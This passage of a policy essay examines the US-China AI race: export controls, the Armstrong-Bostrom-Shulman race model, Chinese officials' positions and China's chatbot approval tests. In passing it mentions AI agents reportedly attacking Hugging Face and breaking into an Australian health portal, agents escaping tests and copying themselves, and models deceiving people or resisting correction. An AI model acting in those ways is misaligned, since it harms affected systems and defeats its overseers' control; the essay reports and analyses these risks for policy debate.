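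This undermines the claim that innovation needs accountable government. In facial recognition, repression brought companies money and customers, and their products helped the government suppress further protest. The study does not show that autocracies innovate more than democracies, since it covered only China, and it counted software products without measuring their quality. Facial recognition is also a favorable case for autocracy, because the police want the product and hold vast amounts of video to train it on. A language model needs chips, which the police cannot supply, and it can produce text the Party forbids.

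Accountability may be worth having even if it does nothing for innovation. Amodei wants to keep it mainly because it protects people from their own government.

### Whether the US could use its lead against its own citizens

Current Affairs, a left-wing magazine, accuses Amodei of dividing the world into good democracies and bad autocracies while handing powerful technology to the US military. AI that can replace police can do so for a president as well as a dictator, and Americans would have little protection if their government used its lead in AI to spy on them.

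Amodei takes this danger seriously. In *Dario's Treebeard Problem*, Ojha lists Amodei's proposals, which include limits on autonomous weapons at home, tighter rules for companies that sell personal data, and a right for citizens to use AI when they deal with the state. Anthropic also refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans. But most of Amodei's proposals need new laws, and a company's refusal only limits the use of its own product.

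American institutions have stopped mass surveillance before, but slowly. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the National Security Agency began secretly collecting the phone records of millions of Americans. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor, leaked the details. An appeals court ruled in May 2015 that the law did not authorize the program, and Congress voted to end it the next month. China has no independent court that could have made such a ruling. Still, ending the program took more than a decade and an illegal leak, and a government with much better AI could do a great deal in that time.

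### Whether the controls look like containment

The other main objection is that China will not treat US control of its chip supply as a safety measure. A Chinese official who reads that Washington wants to "strangle" China's AI industry has good reason to suspect that the goal is containment. Rhodium Group's *All In* described the 2023 controls as a bet that diplomacy could manage the retaliation. After the new rule in November 2026, China's commerce ministry promised unspecified countermeasures, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026).

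A larger US lead could make this worse. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the US cannot simply stop while China continues, but asks how China would react if the US gained an overwhelming advantage. If Beijing believed Aschenbrenner's prediction that a year or two could decide everything, it would have a strong reason to sabotage US data centers or even go to war before the lead became permanent.

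Amodei's side replies that a lead makes agreement easier. Anthropic says that safety talks are most likely to succeed when the US is far ahead, and Aschenbrenner wanted to offer China a share of the benefits if it accepted limits. A weaker country has reason to bargain, but only if it trusts the stronger one to keep its word. China would have to believe that a US government with decisive military superiority would keep sharing those benefits.

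The controls have not prevented talks so far. In November 2024, two years after the first controls, Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The data center rule took effect on November 19, 2026, the day Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, and Trump said they had nevertheless agreed on "joint guardrails". But the nuclear agreement did not slow either country's progress in AI. A limit on frontier models would slow both countries, and China would have to accept it while the US was restricting its access to chips.

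## The view that racing weakens safeguards on both sides

Trump and Amodei both want the US to stay ahead of China, but some researchers think the effort to stay ahead is the main danger, whichever country succeeds. They expect each side to cut safeguards for fear that the other will do so first. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win. He argues that if every country acts on that belief, none will keep a lead for long and all will become less safe.

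### The security dilemma

Two governments can end up in a race that neither wants, spending more without becoming safer. Scholars of international relations call this the security dilemma. A government that fears a rival builds up its forces to be safe. The rival cannot be sure that the new forces are only for defense, so it builds up its own, and the first government sees this as proof that it was right to worry.

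AI lends itself to this kind of misunderstanding. A model that finds software flaws can help a country repair its own networks or break into someone else's, and its rival cannot tell which it intends. Governments also cannot count AI the way they count planes or missiles. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that measurements of AI are imprecise and often wrong, so the two sides may disagree about who is ahead.

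The dilemma exists only if both governments mainly want security. If one wants to dominate the other, its rival's restraint will not reassure it and may encourage it. Amodei fears what Beijing would do with a lead. Rendall and his co-authors think China does not yet seem set on racing to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), but could feel forced to do so if Washington keeps describing the competition as a race.

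### Whether Americans talked themselves into a race

Rendall and colleagues quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, who concludes in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". He worries that the story could become self-fulfilling, because Chinese officials who see the US racing may decide they must race too.

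Something similar happened in the late 1950s, when American politicians and Air Force officers claimed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. By 1961, satellite photographs had shown that it had only a handful. The US went ahead with a large buildup anyway, and the Soviet Union built hundreds of missiles over the rest of the decade. A similar dispute about AI could not be resolved with satellite photographs.

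There is a little evidence that American talk of a race already affects China. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, by a co-author of Ó hÉigeartaigh's, describes a meeting in Shanghai in the summer of 2025, just after the White House had published an AI plan that opens by declaring a race for global dominance. A Chinese participant said the plan made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. This is one person's remark, reported by an American who was there, but it describes the effect Ó hÉigeartaigh fears.

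American companies have for years invoked China to seek government money and oppose regulation. According to a New Yorker report cited by Transformer, OpenAI's Sam Altman told US intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions in government money to keep up. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most mental work as well as people. One official later concluded that Altman was making a sales pitch. In 2024 a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned Californians that a bill requiring safety tests would "let China take the lead on AI".

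The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, traced the same argument through older disputes about privacy and monopoly. In 2018 a photographer captured Mark Zuckerberg's notes for a congressional hearing, which included the point that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies. In 2021 a lobby group for Amazon, Apple, Google and Facebook published a paper calling new competition bills a threat to national security. Twelve former security officials signed a letter with a similar message, and Politico found that all of them had ties to organizations linked to or funded by the big technology companies. At the time, China was penalizing its own companies Alibaba and Tencent under its competition law.

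Companies now want government support as well as freedom from rules. *AI Arms Race 2.0*, a chapter of AI Now's *Artificial Power* (Brennan, Kak and Myers West, 2025), argues that talk of a race also brings them investment, subsidies and official backing, and makes them seem too important to national security to fail.

Companies have an interest in the story of a US-China AI race, but the story can still be true. Transformer acknowledges that the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI, though they have far less money than their American rivals. The industry is also divided, since the chip maker Nvidia loses sales when Washington takes the rivalry seriously.

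This view also includes two explanations that call for different remedies. If fear of China weakens safeguards, better relations with Beijing should help restore them. But if companies mainly use China as a pretext, they would keep resisting regulation after relations improved, and Congress would have to restore the safeguards.

### Being overtaken, going to war and losing control

Losing is one of three risks that Rendall and colleagues name in a race to superintelligence. At most one country can win, and nothing guarantees that it will be the US. If the US cut its safeguards to win and still lost, it would be without both the lead and the protection those safeguards gave.

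Racing could also lead to war. It would speed up the automation of warfare and leave leaders less time to decide in a crisis. A government that was falling behind might hand part of the decision to launch nuclear weapons to a machine. The Soviet Union came close to this with its "dead hand" system, designed to launch a retaliatory strike if an attack killed the leadership. A government that expected its rival to gain a decisive advantage might also attack first.

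The paper gives good reasons to doubt that last danger. Policymakers tend to treat superintelligence as science fiction, and neither nuclear power is likely to bomb the other's data centers over research that looks harmless. The political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures would keep nuclear forces safe even from superintelligent AI. But fear of a first strike could make both sides quicker to shoot in a crisis, for example over Taiwan, which makes much of the world's supply of advanced chips.

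Rendall and his co-authors consider loss of control the gravest of the three risks, and the only new one. An AI system may learn goals that differ from those its developers intended, and a far more capable system might prevent anyone from correcting it. The likelihood of this is disputed. In a 2023 survey they cite, 40 percent of AI researchers saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. A race would divert staff from safety research and leave less time to study the problem. It would also promote secrecy, which makes both public debate and cooperation between the two countries harder.

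Some people who want the US to win share this worry. Alexandr Wang, then the head of Scale AI, bought a full-page newspaper ad in January 2025 telling Trump that America must win "the AI War". The same year, he and two co-authors warned in *Superintelligence Strategy* that officials might accept "a double-digit risk of losing control" rather than fall behind. They compared this to the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red".

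### A model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, used a simple mathematical model to show how such a choice can come about. Teams compete to build the first powerful AI, under these rules:

- Each team has a certain capability and chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions).
- Safety costs speed. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins.
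- The winner's AI works safely with probability *s*. Otherwise it causes a disaster. At a safety level of 0.8, the chance of disaster is 20 percent.
- A team values its own safe win at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's safe win at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 a team does not care who wins. At *e* = 1 a rival's safe win is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by *D* and has safety level *s*. The weaker team can overtake only by choosing a safety level below *s* − *D*, so overtaking is worth just under *s* − *D* to it at best. If it accepts second place, the leader wins safely with probability *s*, which is worth *s*(1 − *e*) to the weaker team. It therefore overtakes only if *s* − *D* is greater than *s*(1 − *e*), or equivalently if *s* is greater than *D*/*e*.

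The leader can always respond by lowering its own safety slightly to regain the lead. Both teams keep lowering their safety until the leader's reaches *D*/*e*, where the weaker team no longer gains by going lower. If *D*/*e* is 1 or more, the leader can maintain full safety.

| Lead (*D*) | Enmity (*e*) | Leader's safety (*D*/*e*) | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.8 | 20% |
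| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% |

In the second case, second place is worth 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 to the weaker team, and overtaking is also worth 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2, so it has no reason to cut safety further. If the leader kept its safety at 0.8, second place would be worth 0.4 and overtaking almost 0.6, so the weaker team would overtake.

### What fear does to safety

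In this model, fear of the other side's political system counts as enmity. An American who expects a Chinese victory to end in worldwide dictatorship has an enmity close to 1. So does a Chinese official who expects an American victory to end in the overthrow of the Communist Party. Whether or not the fear is justified, doubling the enmity halves the leader's safety, unless the lead is large enough to allow full safety anyway.

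Armstrong and colleagues assume that all teams have the same enmity. However, only the weaker team's enmity matters in the calculation above, because that team decides whether to overtake. As long as the US leads, then, the safety of American AI depends on how much Beijing fears an American victory.

The model also supports Anthropic's argument that a wider lead increases safety. At an enmity of 0.5, doubling the lead from 0.1 to 0.2 doubles the leader's safety. But measures that widen the lead may also raise enmity. If chip controls doubled the US lead from 0.1 to 0.2 and also doubled China's enmity from 0.25 to 0.5, safety would stay at 0.4.

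None of these numbers can be measured in the real world. Nobody knows what a six-month lead is worth on the model's scale, so the formula shows whether safety rises or falls but not how likely a disaster is.

### Why knowing more can be dangerous

"Racing to the Precipice" reports the surprising result that information makes the race more dangerous. It compares teams that know everyone's capability, teams that know only their own, and teams that know nobody's, including their own. The last group is always the safest. For two teams whose capabilities fall at random between 0 and 1, with an enmity of 1, the paper's formulas give a 50 percent chance of disaster if neither team knows any capabilities and 67 percent if both know everyone's. With an enmity of 0.5, the chances are 0 and about 42 percent.

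Teams that know the race is close have a strong reason to cut corners on safety. If a team does not know where it stands, each cut only slightly improves its chance of winning, and raises the risk of disaster if it would have won anyway.

This finding is uncomfortable for anyone who publishes comparisons of American and Chinese models, which show both governments how close the race is. But it is a weak argument for secrecy, which Armstrong and his co-authors note can undermine trust and make agreements harder to reach. They also looked only at what teams know about each other's capability. Knowing that a rival has kept its safeguards could reduce the danger, because it removes a reason to cut one's own.

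### Whether there is only one winner

The model assumes that the race has a finish line and a single winner. Many experts do not expect this. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sorts expert opinion into three groups. Some expect the first country with superintelligence to overpower all others. Some expect people to lose control of it. The rest expect AI to take over much human work without making any one country dominant. If the last group is right, a country that comes second loses money and influence but keeps its independence, and enmity should be low.

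A country could win the race for good only if its lead stopped shrinking. Ó hÉigeartaigh, quoted by Amadori and colleagues, says the strong version of the race story assumes that AI will speed up AI research and that the leader can then hold or widen the gap indefinitely. He calls it plausible that AI development will reach such a point. So far the gap between the two countries has moved by a few months in either direction, and Chinese companies have kept finding ways to follow.

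However, even a mistaken belief that the competition has a finish line could start a race. A government cuts safeguards because of what it expects, and the damage may be done before it learns that second place was tolerable.

### Whether safety only slows developers down

The model also treats safety purely as a disadvantage to developers. A reader objected in *AI arms race*, a LessWrong forum discussion, that developers need some safety for their systems to work in the real world at all. One example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains an AI system on people's ratings of its answers. Safety researchers helped develop it to make AI do what people want, and it made ChatGPT possible.

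Abiri similarly argues that clear regulation reduces uncertainty and attracts investment, and that emission standards for cars helped create Tesla and its Chinese rival BYD. Tesla earned billions of dollars by selling credits to carmakers that missed their targets. But Abiri acknowledges that much of the research on regulation and innovation concerns environmental rules. One review he cites found that such rules generally have small effects on competitiveness and can encourage cleaner technology. AI may be different, because a delay of a few months matters more in a field where a model is out of date within a year.

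If safety helps sell AI, competition could strengthen safeguards instead of weakening them. This is probably true of faults that customers notice, since a bank will not buy a model that leaks its clients' data. But the bank has little reason to pay for tests of whether the model could help a stranger make a biological weapon. Companies have the weakest commercial reason to prevent the harms that worry Rendall and Abiri most, because those harms fall on people who are not their customers.

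Abiri also doubts that deregulation gives a country a lasting lead. He cites figures showing that the performance gap between US and Chinese models fell from nine to two percent in 13 months. A gap of a few percent can still mean a lag of several months, so this does not prove that the lead has disappeared. His stronger point is that a government that scraps a safeguard may gain a few months but lack the safeguard for much longer.

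### Whether each country is a single team

Neither country acts as one team. OpenAI and Anthropic are often only weeks apart, and in the model the leader's safety depends on its nearest rival, even if both are in the same country. American companies presumably fear each other's success less than they fear China's. But if one led another by 0.02 and the enmity between them was only 0.1, the leader's safety would be 0.2, as low as in the worst case in the table.

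Adding teams usually raises the risk of disaster. If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, enmity is 1 and capabilities fall between 0 and 1, going from two teams to five raises the chance of disaster from 50 to 80 percent.

A government can stop a race to the bottom among its own companies by requiring the same tests of all of them. No authority can do this for the US and China, as Rendall and colleagues point out. Even without Beijing's cooperation, Congress could remove much of the pressure that American developers put on each other. Yet opponents of laws requiring such tests cite China as the reason not to pass them.

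### Whether one country can hold back alone

According to the online essay *Counter-considerations on AI arms races*, supporters of racing often say that China would race whatever the US did. If so, American restraint would only give China the lead.

In the model, a leader that refuses to cut safety gives up its lead but may still be better off. Suppose the US leads by 0.1, enmity is 0.5 on both sides, and the US refuses to go below full safety. China then wins with a safety level of just under 0.9. The chance of disaster is about 10 percent, compared with 80 percent if both had raced. The US values a safe Chinese victory at 0.5, so its expected payoff is about 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, more than twice the 0.2 it would expect from racing. If American enmity were 1, a Chinese victory would be worth nothing to the US, and racing would be the better choice.

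Whether to hold back therefore depends on how bad a Chinese victory would be compared with a disaster, and this is where Amodei and his critics differ most. The case for holding back also assumes that China would take as much care as it could while still winning. If China were careless, the benefit of holding back would disappear, and it is hard to imagine a US president choosing to lose on that assumption.

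Most safeguards do not require a choice between safety and keeping a lead. Astral Codex Ten's estimate suggests that testing would not slow progress enough to use up a lead of several months, though a long pause in development would.

Rendall and his co-authors suggest that one country can also act alone by researching safety and sharing the results. No government wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligent system. During the Cold War, the US told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that prevent anyone from using a nuclear weapon without authorization. The locks made Soviet weapons safer for Americans too, without making the weapons more powerful. In AI, safety research is harder to separate from research that makes systems more capable. Human feedback training made models easier to control and also far more useful, so sharing a similar discovery today could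 help China catch up.

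## The view of the Chinese government and Chinese analysts

The Chinese government accepts that AI could escape human control, but it rejects American calls to slow development. It blames the rivalry on US efforts to hold China back and wants the United Nations (UN) to lead in making common rules. Chinese scholars and scientists share much of this view, though some would go further than their government in limiting the most powerful systems.

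### Development and security together

Chinese officials rarely mention the development of AI without its security. On September 15, 2026, the Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said China put "equal emphasis" on the two and wanted AI to be "safe, reliable and controllable", according to Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026). The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, so it covers more than either English word does. Both a model that helps someone build a weapon and a chatbot that criticizes the Party threaten *anquan*. The minister of state security, Chen Yixin, has warned that misuse of AI could endanger political security and ideological stability as well as critical infrastructure, according to Vesti.bg's *Китай отговори*, a Bulgarian report that draws on Bloomberg.

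Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative, the main statement of China's position, in October 2023. It calls for AI to stay under human control, for stricter testing of riskier systems, and for every country to have an equal right to develop AI whatever its political system. It also supports UN talks on an international body to govern AI. The Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025 repeats the call for common safety rules but gives more space to development, including data centers, open-source software and help for poorer countries.

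Xi has since spoken more directly about losing control of AI. In July 2026 he told a conference in Shanghai that countries needed monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems to "ensure that AI is always under human control". *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes the speech. It is a memo by MIRI, an American group that wants to halt work on superintelligence. MIRI chose statements that show a willingness to cooperate, so the memo is a better guide to what Chinese leaders have said than to what they would accept.

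Beijing's preference for the UN rests partly on an argument about fairness. Qiushi's *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026), published on the website of the Party's main theory journal, cites World Bank figures showing that a few rich countries have 87 percent of large AI models and 91 percent of the industry's venture capital. Rules written by those countries alone would leave out most of the world. The UN also suits China's interests, because developing countries form a majority there and China has a veto in the Security Council. But the UN has no inspectors who could enter a data center. Beijing does not rely on the UN alone. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that in late September Guo called talks with Washington an "important pathway" to global governance.

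### Whether chip controls caused the rivalry

In the 2023 initiative, China opposed using technological monopolies and "unilateral coercive measures" to disrupt the AI supply chain. The initiative did not name the United States, but the US had introduced its broad chip controls a year earlier. Chinese experts describe some of China's restrictions as a response. In talks hosted by NCUSCR, an American organization that brings together experts from the two countries, Chinese participants called China's 2025 licensing rules for rare earths "reciprocal actions" (NCUSCR, 2026). Rare earths are metals used in magnets and electronics, and China dominates their processing.

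The rivalry began before the US export controls, though the controls have certainly made it worse. In 2017, five years before the first broad controls, China announced that it aimed to become the world's main center of AI innovation by 2030. China's policy of military-civil fusion, which Washington gave as a reason for the controls, is also older than they are. Beijing can reply that wanting to lead in a technology is normal, and that only the United States has tried to cut the other country off from it.

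### Why Beijing rejects a slowdown

In September 2026, Amodei called for a slower pace and also wanted democracies to stay as far ahead of autocracies as possible. Two days later, Guo said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). Many news outlets reported Guo's remark as a rejection of the proposed slowdown.

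Guo may have been objecting to talk of a Chinese threat rather than to warnings about AI. *AI development concerns common well-being of all humanity*, in the Party newspaper Global Times, translates his words as "spreading threat narratives" rather than "fear-mongering". It adds that the reporter's question had also mentioned Amodei's claim that Chinese AI threatens US national security. The day after his remarks, Guo called for stronger safeguards to keep AI from getting out of control.

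Still, Beijing has good reason to oppose Amodei's proposed slowdown. In CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development*, Leia Wang of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, says that China's government sees such calls as an American effort "to assert its technological dominance". If both countries slowed down equally, the US would stay ahead, and Amodei also wants to tighten chip controls. Global Times called his proposal a "Cold War playbook", according to NDTV Profit's *China Differs On Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call*. But Guo did not suggest any terms on which China would slow down.

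### Accountability under Party rule

Chinese officials do not accept that accountability requires competing parties or courts that can overrule the leadership. In a 2021 white paper, *China: Democracy That Works*, the government described a "whole-process people's democracy", in which citizens vote for local congresses, take part in consultations and send in complaints. It argued that a political system should be judged by whether it solves people's problems.

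The Party also has written rules on accountability, which it revised in 2019. Party bodies and senior officials must answer for failures in their areas, and in serious cases they remain liable after they change jobs or retire. The Party does police itself, which Xi calls "self-revolution", and discipline authorities punished 889,000 people in 2024. Under ethical norms for AI from 2021, people are ultimately responsible for what the technology does, and those who develop or use it must not evade review. But neither these norms nor the Party's rules make the leaders answer to anyone outside the Party.

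### Whether China can act faster on AI risk

Supporters of China's system argue that a government able to direct companies can act without waiting for a divided legislature or a lawsuit. Yang (2026), in *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么*, counts the "new whole-nation system", which concentrates state and private resources on national priorities, among China's advantages in AI. Yang is writing about research, but others make a similar argument about safety. Zhong (2026), in *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？*, a commentary on Qiushi's website, blames the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face on an American approach that leaves AI to the market and pays too little attention to safety. Zhong also argues that the European Union's strict rules hold back innovation, which leaves China as the country with the right balance.

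China's leaders can stop a company quickly. In November 2020 regulators halted the share sale of the financial technology company Ant Group, which would have been the largest in history, two days before trading was due to start. An American regulator that blocked an AI model at such short notice would probably face a lawsuit.

Critics answer that no one outside the Party can check whether it uses this power to reduce risk. The outbreak of Covid-19 in Wuhan supports both arguments. On January 23, 2020, once its leaders had decided to act, the government closed off the city of 11 million people within hours. But three weeks earlier, police had reprimanded the doctor Li Wenliang for warning colleagues about the disease. After Li died of it, the state's anti-corruption agency investigated, and Wuhan's police withdrew the reprimand and disciplined two officers.

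An accident at a Chinese AI company could stay hidden in the same way. Zhong knew about the Hugging Face attack because OpenAI had disclosed its part in it. *中美AI “拐点”？* (2026), from the state broadcaster CCTV News, uses a CNN report to show the dangers of American military AI. According to CNN, a chatbot had misidentified a merchant ship's cargo, and US forces were preparing to board the ship before an officer checked the intelligence. Chinese reporters could not freely publish a similar story about the PLA. Even in a more open system, though, companies can disclose incidents late. CCTV also reported that an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government health data portal in June 2026, and that OpenAI did not tell Australia until September 10.

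Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* finds that in both China and the United States, the people who know most about testing AI models often lack authority, while the agencies with authority lack the expertise to test frontier models. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* points out that Chinese companies also have some freedom from the government. So although China can act faster than the United States when its top leaders agree on a danger, it may not find the danger any sooner.

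### Liu Chong's proposal for a common language

Some Chinese analysts want practical cooperation with the US even if the rivalry gets worse. Liu Chong heads a center for technology and strategy at CICIR, a think tank affiliated with the Ministry of State Security. In September 2026 he proposed that the two countries first agree on what they mean by AI risk, according to Choi, in *AI 기술 패권 경쟁속 중국 '위험 공통언어 만들자 美에 제안*, a Korean report based on the South China Morning Post. They would need shared answers to questions such as these:

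- How much can an AI system do on its own before its autonomy becomes dangerous?
- Which kinds of behavior by a model count as a security incident?
- At what level of risk should a developer slow or stop training?

Liu doubts that governments can draw fixed red lines while the technology changes so quickly. He prefers responses that become stronger as the risk grows. For example, the two countries might agree to warn each other if an AI agent escaped from a test, and to stop training the model if it began copying itself to outside computers. Neither would have to share its models' parameters or adopt the other's industrial policy.

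In his last question, Liu goes further than Guo's public statements by accepting that developers may sometimes have to stop. But he says US companies should take the lead in disclosing risks because many of their best models are closed. Chinese companies publish the parameters of many of their best models, but these do not show what went wrong during training or testing. Flexible levels also leave more room for dispute than a red line, since each government could rate its own incidents as minor.

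Liu's proposal is unlikely to offend the leadership, since CICIR is linked to the security ministry, but that link does not make it official policy. In *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters*, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University also argues for cooperation, warning that governments may find it hard to tell an AI malfunction from a deliberate attack.

### Scientists who warn of losing control

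Zeng Yi, who studies AI at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, told the UN Security Council in 2023 that AI could cause human extinction, and he has signed a call to pause the largest AI experiments. In China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026), he told a commentator for the People's Daily, the Party's main newspaper, that it was better to "slow down a bit to lay a solid foundation for safety" and that countries with advanced AI had a greater duty to prevent reckless development. The interview was published seven months before Guo's remarks about fear-mongering, so calls for a slowdown can appear in state media, at least when they come from Chinese scientists rather than an American rival.

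MIRI lists Zeng among the leaders of China's AI safety institute, along with the computer scientist Andrew Yao and the governance scholar Xue Lan. Yao has warned that sufficiently intelligent models "will deceive people".

Party publications have expressed different views of AI's dangers. In June 2026 Yang called the fear that machines would replace people a misunderstanding, and described AI as a tool without a mind of its own. In November, Qiushi warned that during an "intelligence explosion", or rapid growth in AI's abilities, AI might develop goals that people did not intend and threaten human survival. According to jacquesthibs, Matt Sheehan, an American expert on Chinese AI policy, called this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative outlet. But Qiushi did not call for slower development, and the warning may be the journal's own view rather than a change of policy.

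### Whether China is racing toward superintelligence

China's main policy on AI is about using it, whereas many American arguments for speed assume that China is racing to build superintelligence. In the "AI Plus" plan of August 2025, the government set out to spread AI through science, industry, consumer services and public administration. It wants AI agents, smart devices and similar applications to reach more than 70 percent penetration by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. The plan set no target for AGI. By contrast, a commission that advises the US Congress recommended a program like the Manhattan Project in 2024 to reach AGI first, as Rendall and colleagues note.

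Spending also suggests that China is not making an all-out push. In 2025 the government set up a national AI fund of 60 billion yuan, or about $8 billion. Its 2024 chip fund was much larger, at 344 billion yuan, but chips are useful for ordinary applications as well as for superintelligence. In February 2025 Alibaba promised to invest 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, in AI and cloud computing over three years, while Microsoft planned to spend about $80 billion on AI data centers in a single financial year.

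Beijing's reluctance to let in Nvidia's H200 chips is even stronger evidence of how it sees the competition. A government that expected the first country with superintelligence to dominate the world would want every advanced chip it could get. Putting Chinese processors first makes sense if Beijing expects a long competition in which self-reliance matters more than a few months of progress.

The other reading starts with the companies, several of whose leaders want to build AGI. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that his problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. Xiao (2026) writes in *中美应共同推进人工智能安全建设* that Liang and Tang Jie, a co-founder of Zhipu (Z.ai), have recently stressed safety testing in public. jacquesthibs writes that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", but has the impression that Chinese companies believe in AGI more than in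 superintelligence. Alibaba is a clear exception. Its chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in September 2025 that AGI was only a beginning and that superintelligence was the ultimate goal.

The government has not ruled out that goal either. In April 2023 the Politburo, the Party's top policy body, told officials to attach importance to developing *tongyong rengong zhineng*, which can mean either AGI or general-purpose AI such as chatbots. A secret program would not appear in any published plan. China may also be concentrating on adoption because it lacks the chips for anything more ambitious. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, says China is close enough to believe it can catch up.

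The evidence suggests that several Chinese companies are trying to build AGI or something beyond it, while the government prioritizes adoption and self-reliance. The government could change course if Chinese factories start producing enough advanced chips, or if its leaders become convinced that the US is about to gain a decisive lead.

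## What restrains China's AI companies

A company must satisfy the CAC before it offers a chatbot to the public, so China's civilian AI companies are more constrained than many advocates of cutting US oversight assume. But the CAC checks mainly for forbidden speech. It does much less to check whether a model could help someone build a weapon or break into a network, or could escape its developer's control.

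### From trained model to public chatbot

China's 2023 generative AI measures apply to companies that offer a language model to the public in mainland China, for example through an app. They also apply to companies that only sell other businesses access to a model, as AppInChina's *What is China's AIGC Filing?* explains. They do not apply to a model that a company keeps for its own staff.

The company begins with a security assessment, which it can carry out itself or give to a contractor. TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, set out what the assessment must cover in February 2024, and a national standard with similar tests took effect in November 2025. Tech Jack Solutions, which sells compliance advice, lists the sizes of the keyword and question sets. The main tests work as follows:

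- Staff read at least 4,000 randomly chosen items of training data. At least 96 percent must be free of illegal or harmful content, so no more than 160 may fail.
- The company compiles at least 10,000 keywords for its filters and updates the list every week.
- It prepares at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks. Testers put 1,000 of them to the model, and at least 900 answers must be acceptable.
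- It prepares at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and 500 that it should answer. In samples of 300 from each set, the model must refuse at least 285 of the first and no more than 15 of the second.

The last test stops a company from passing with a chatbot that refuses all political questions. The questions the chatbot should answer cover subjects such as China's political system, history and heroes, so it has to discuss them in terms the Party accepts.

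The company then files the results, its keyword list and its test questions with the provincial office of the CAC, which passes them on to Beijing. Officials also question the model themselves. In July 2024 an employee of an AI company in Hangzhou told the Financial Times that its model had failed the first time for reasons that were not very clear, and that the whole process took months. A separate filing describes the algorithm and the people responsible for it. That typically takes up to 40 working days, according to AppInChina's *What is China's AI Algorithm Filing?*

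Experts disagree about whether this amounts to a license. ChinaTalk's *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* contrasts the legal scholar Angela Zhang, who reports that many companies now merely register their assessments, with Matt Sheehan, who found that regulators had begun to treat registration more like licensing. Both may be right, because a company that builds an app on someone else's approved model goes through a lighter procedure than the model's developer. The CAC does let many services through, and 346 had completed the filing by the end of March 2025.

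The company must also build in labels before launch. A visible label shows users that AI made the content, and a hidden label in the file's metadata lets other platforms detect that. The burden is mostly engineering work, though some customers will dislike a visible mark on their pictures and videos.

After launch, the company must handle complaints, remove illegal content and adjust the model so that it does not produce it again. Under guidance from September 2025, it should report serious incidents to the authorities at once if, for example, they affect more than 10,000 users or happen five times in a day, according to Mondaq's *2025年中国人工智能治理的关键进展*. Serious incidents include a large data leak and a grave violation of "core socialist values", the Party's official list of virtues.

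### How long the review holds companies up

The longest known delay came at the beginning, when Baidu presented its chatbot Ernie Bot in March 2023 but could not open it to the general public until August 31, two weeks after the measures took effect. That delay of five and a half months is about as long as the entire US lead in AI today. Other Chinese companies also held back chatbots for months while the CAC finished the rules, according to *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report carried by The Standard.

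That delay doesn't seem to recur with every new model. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai have released new versions every few months, which would be hard if each one waited half a year for approval. A large company has to assign some staff to the review and perhaps wait weeks, but a start-up without contacts at the CAC may find the process much harder. American companies need no such approval, so the burden is still heavier for Chinese ones.

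### The rules since 2023

| Rule | Date | Who must follow it |
|---|---|---|
| Generative AI measures | In force August 15, 2023 | Companies offering generative AI to the public in mainland China |
| Labelling rules | In force September 1, 2025 | Companies whose services generate content, and platforms that spread it |
| AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 | September 15, 2025 | Nobody by law; it advises developers, providers and users |
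| Amended Cybersecurity Law | In force January 1, 2026 | Operators of networks and online services |
| Policy on AI agents | May 8, 2026 | Developers and users of agents, mostly through later standards |
| Rules on human-like services | In force July 15, 2026 | Companies offering AI companions and similar services to the public |
| AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 | September 14, 2026 | Nobody by law; it updates version 2.0 |

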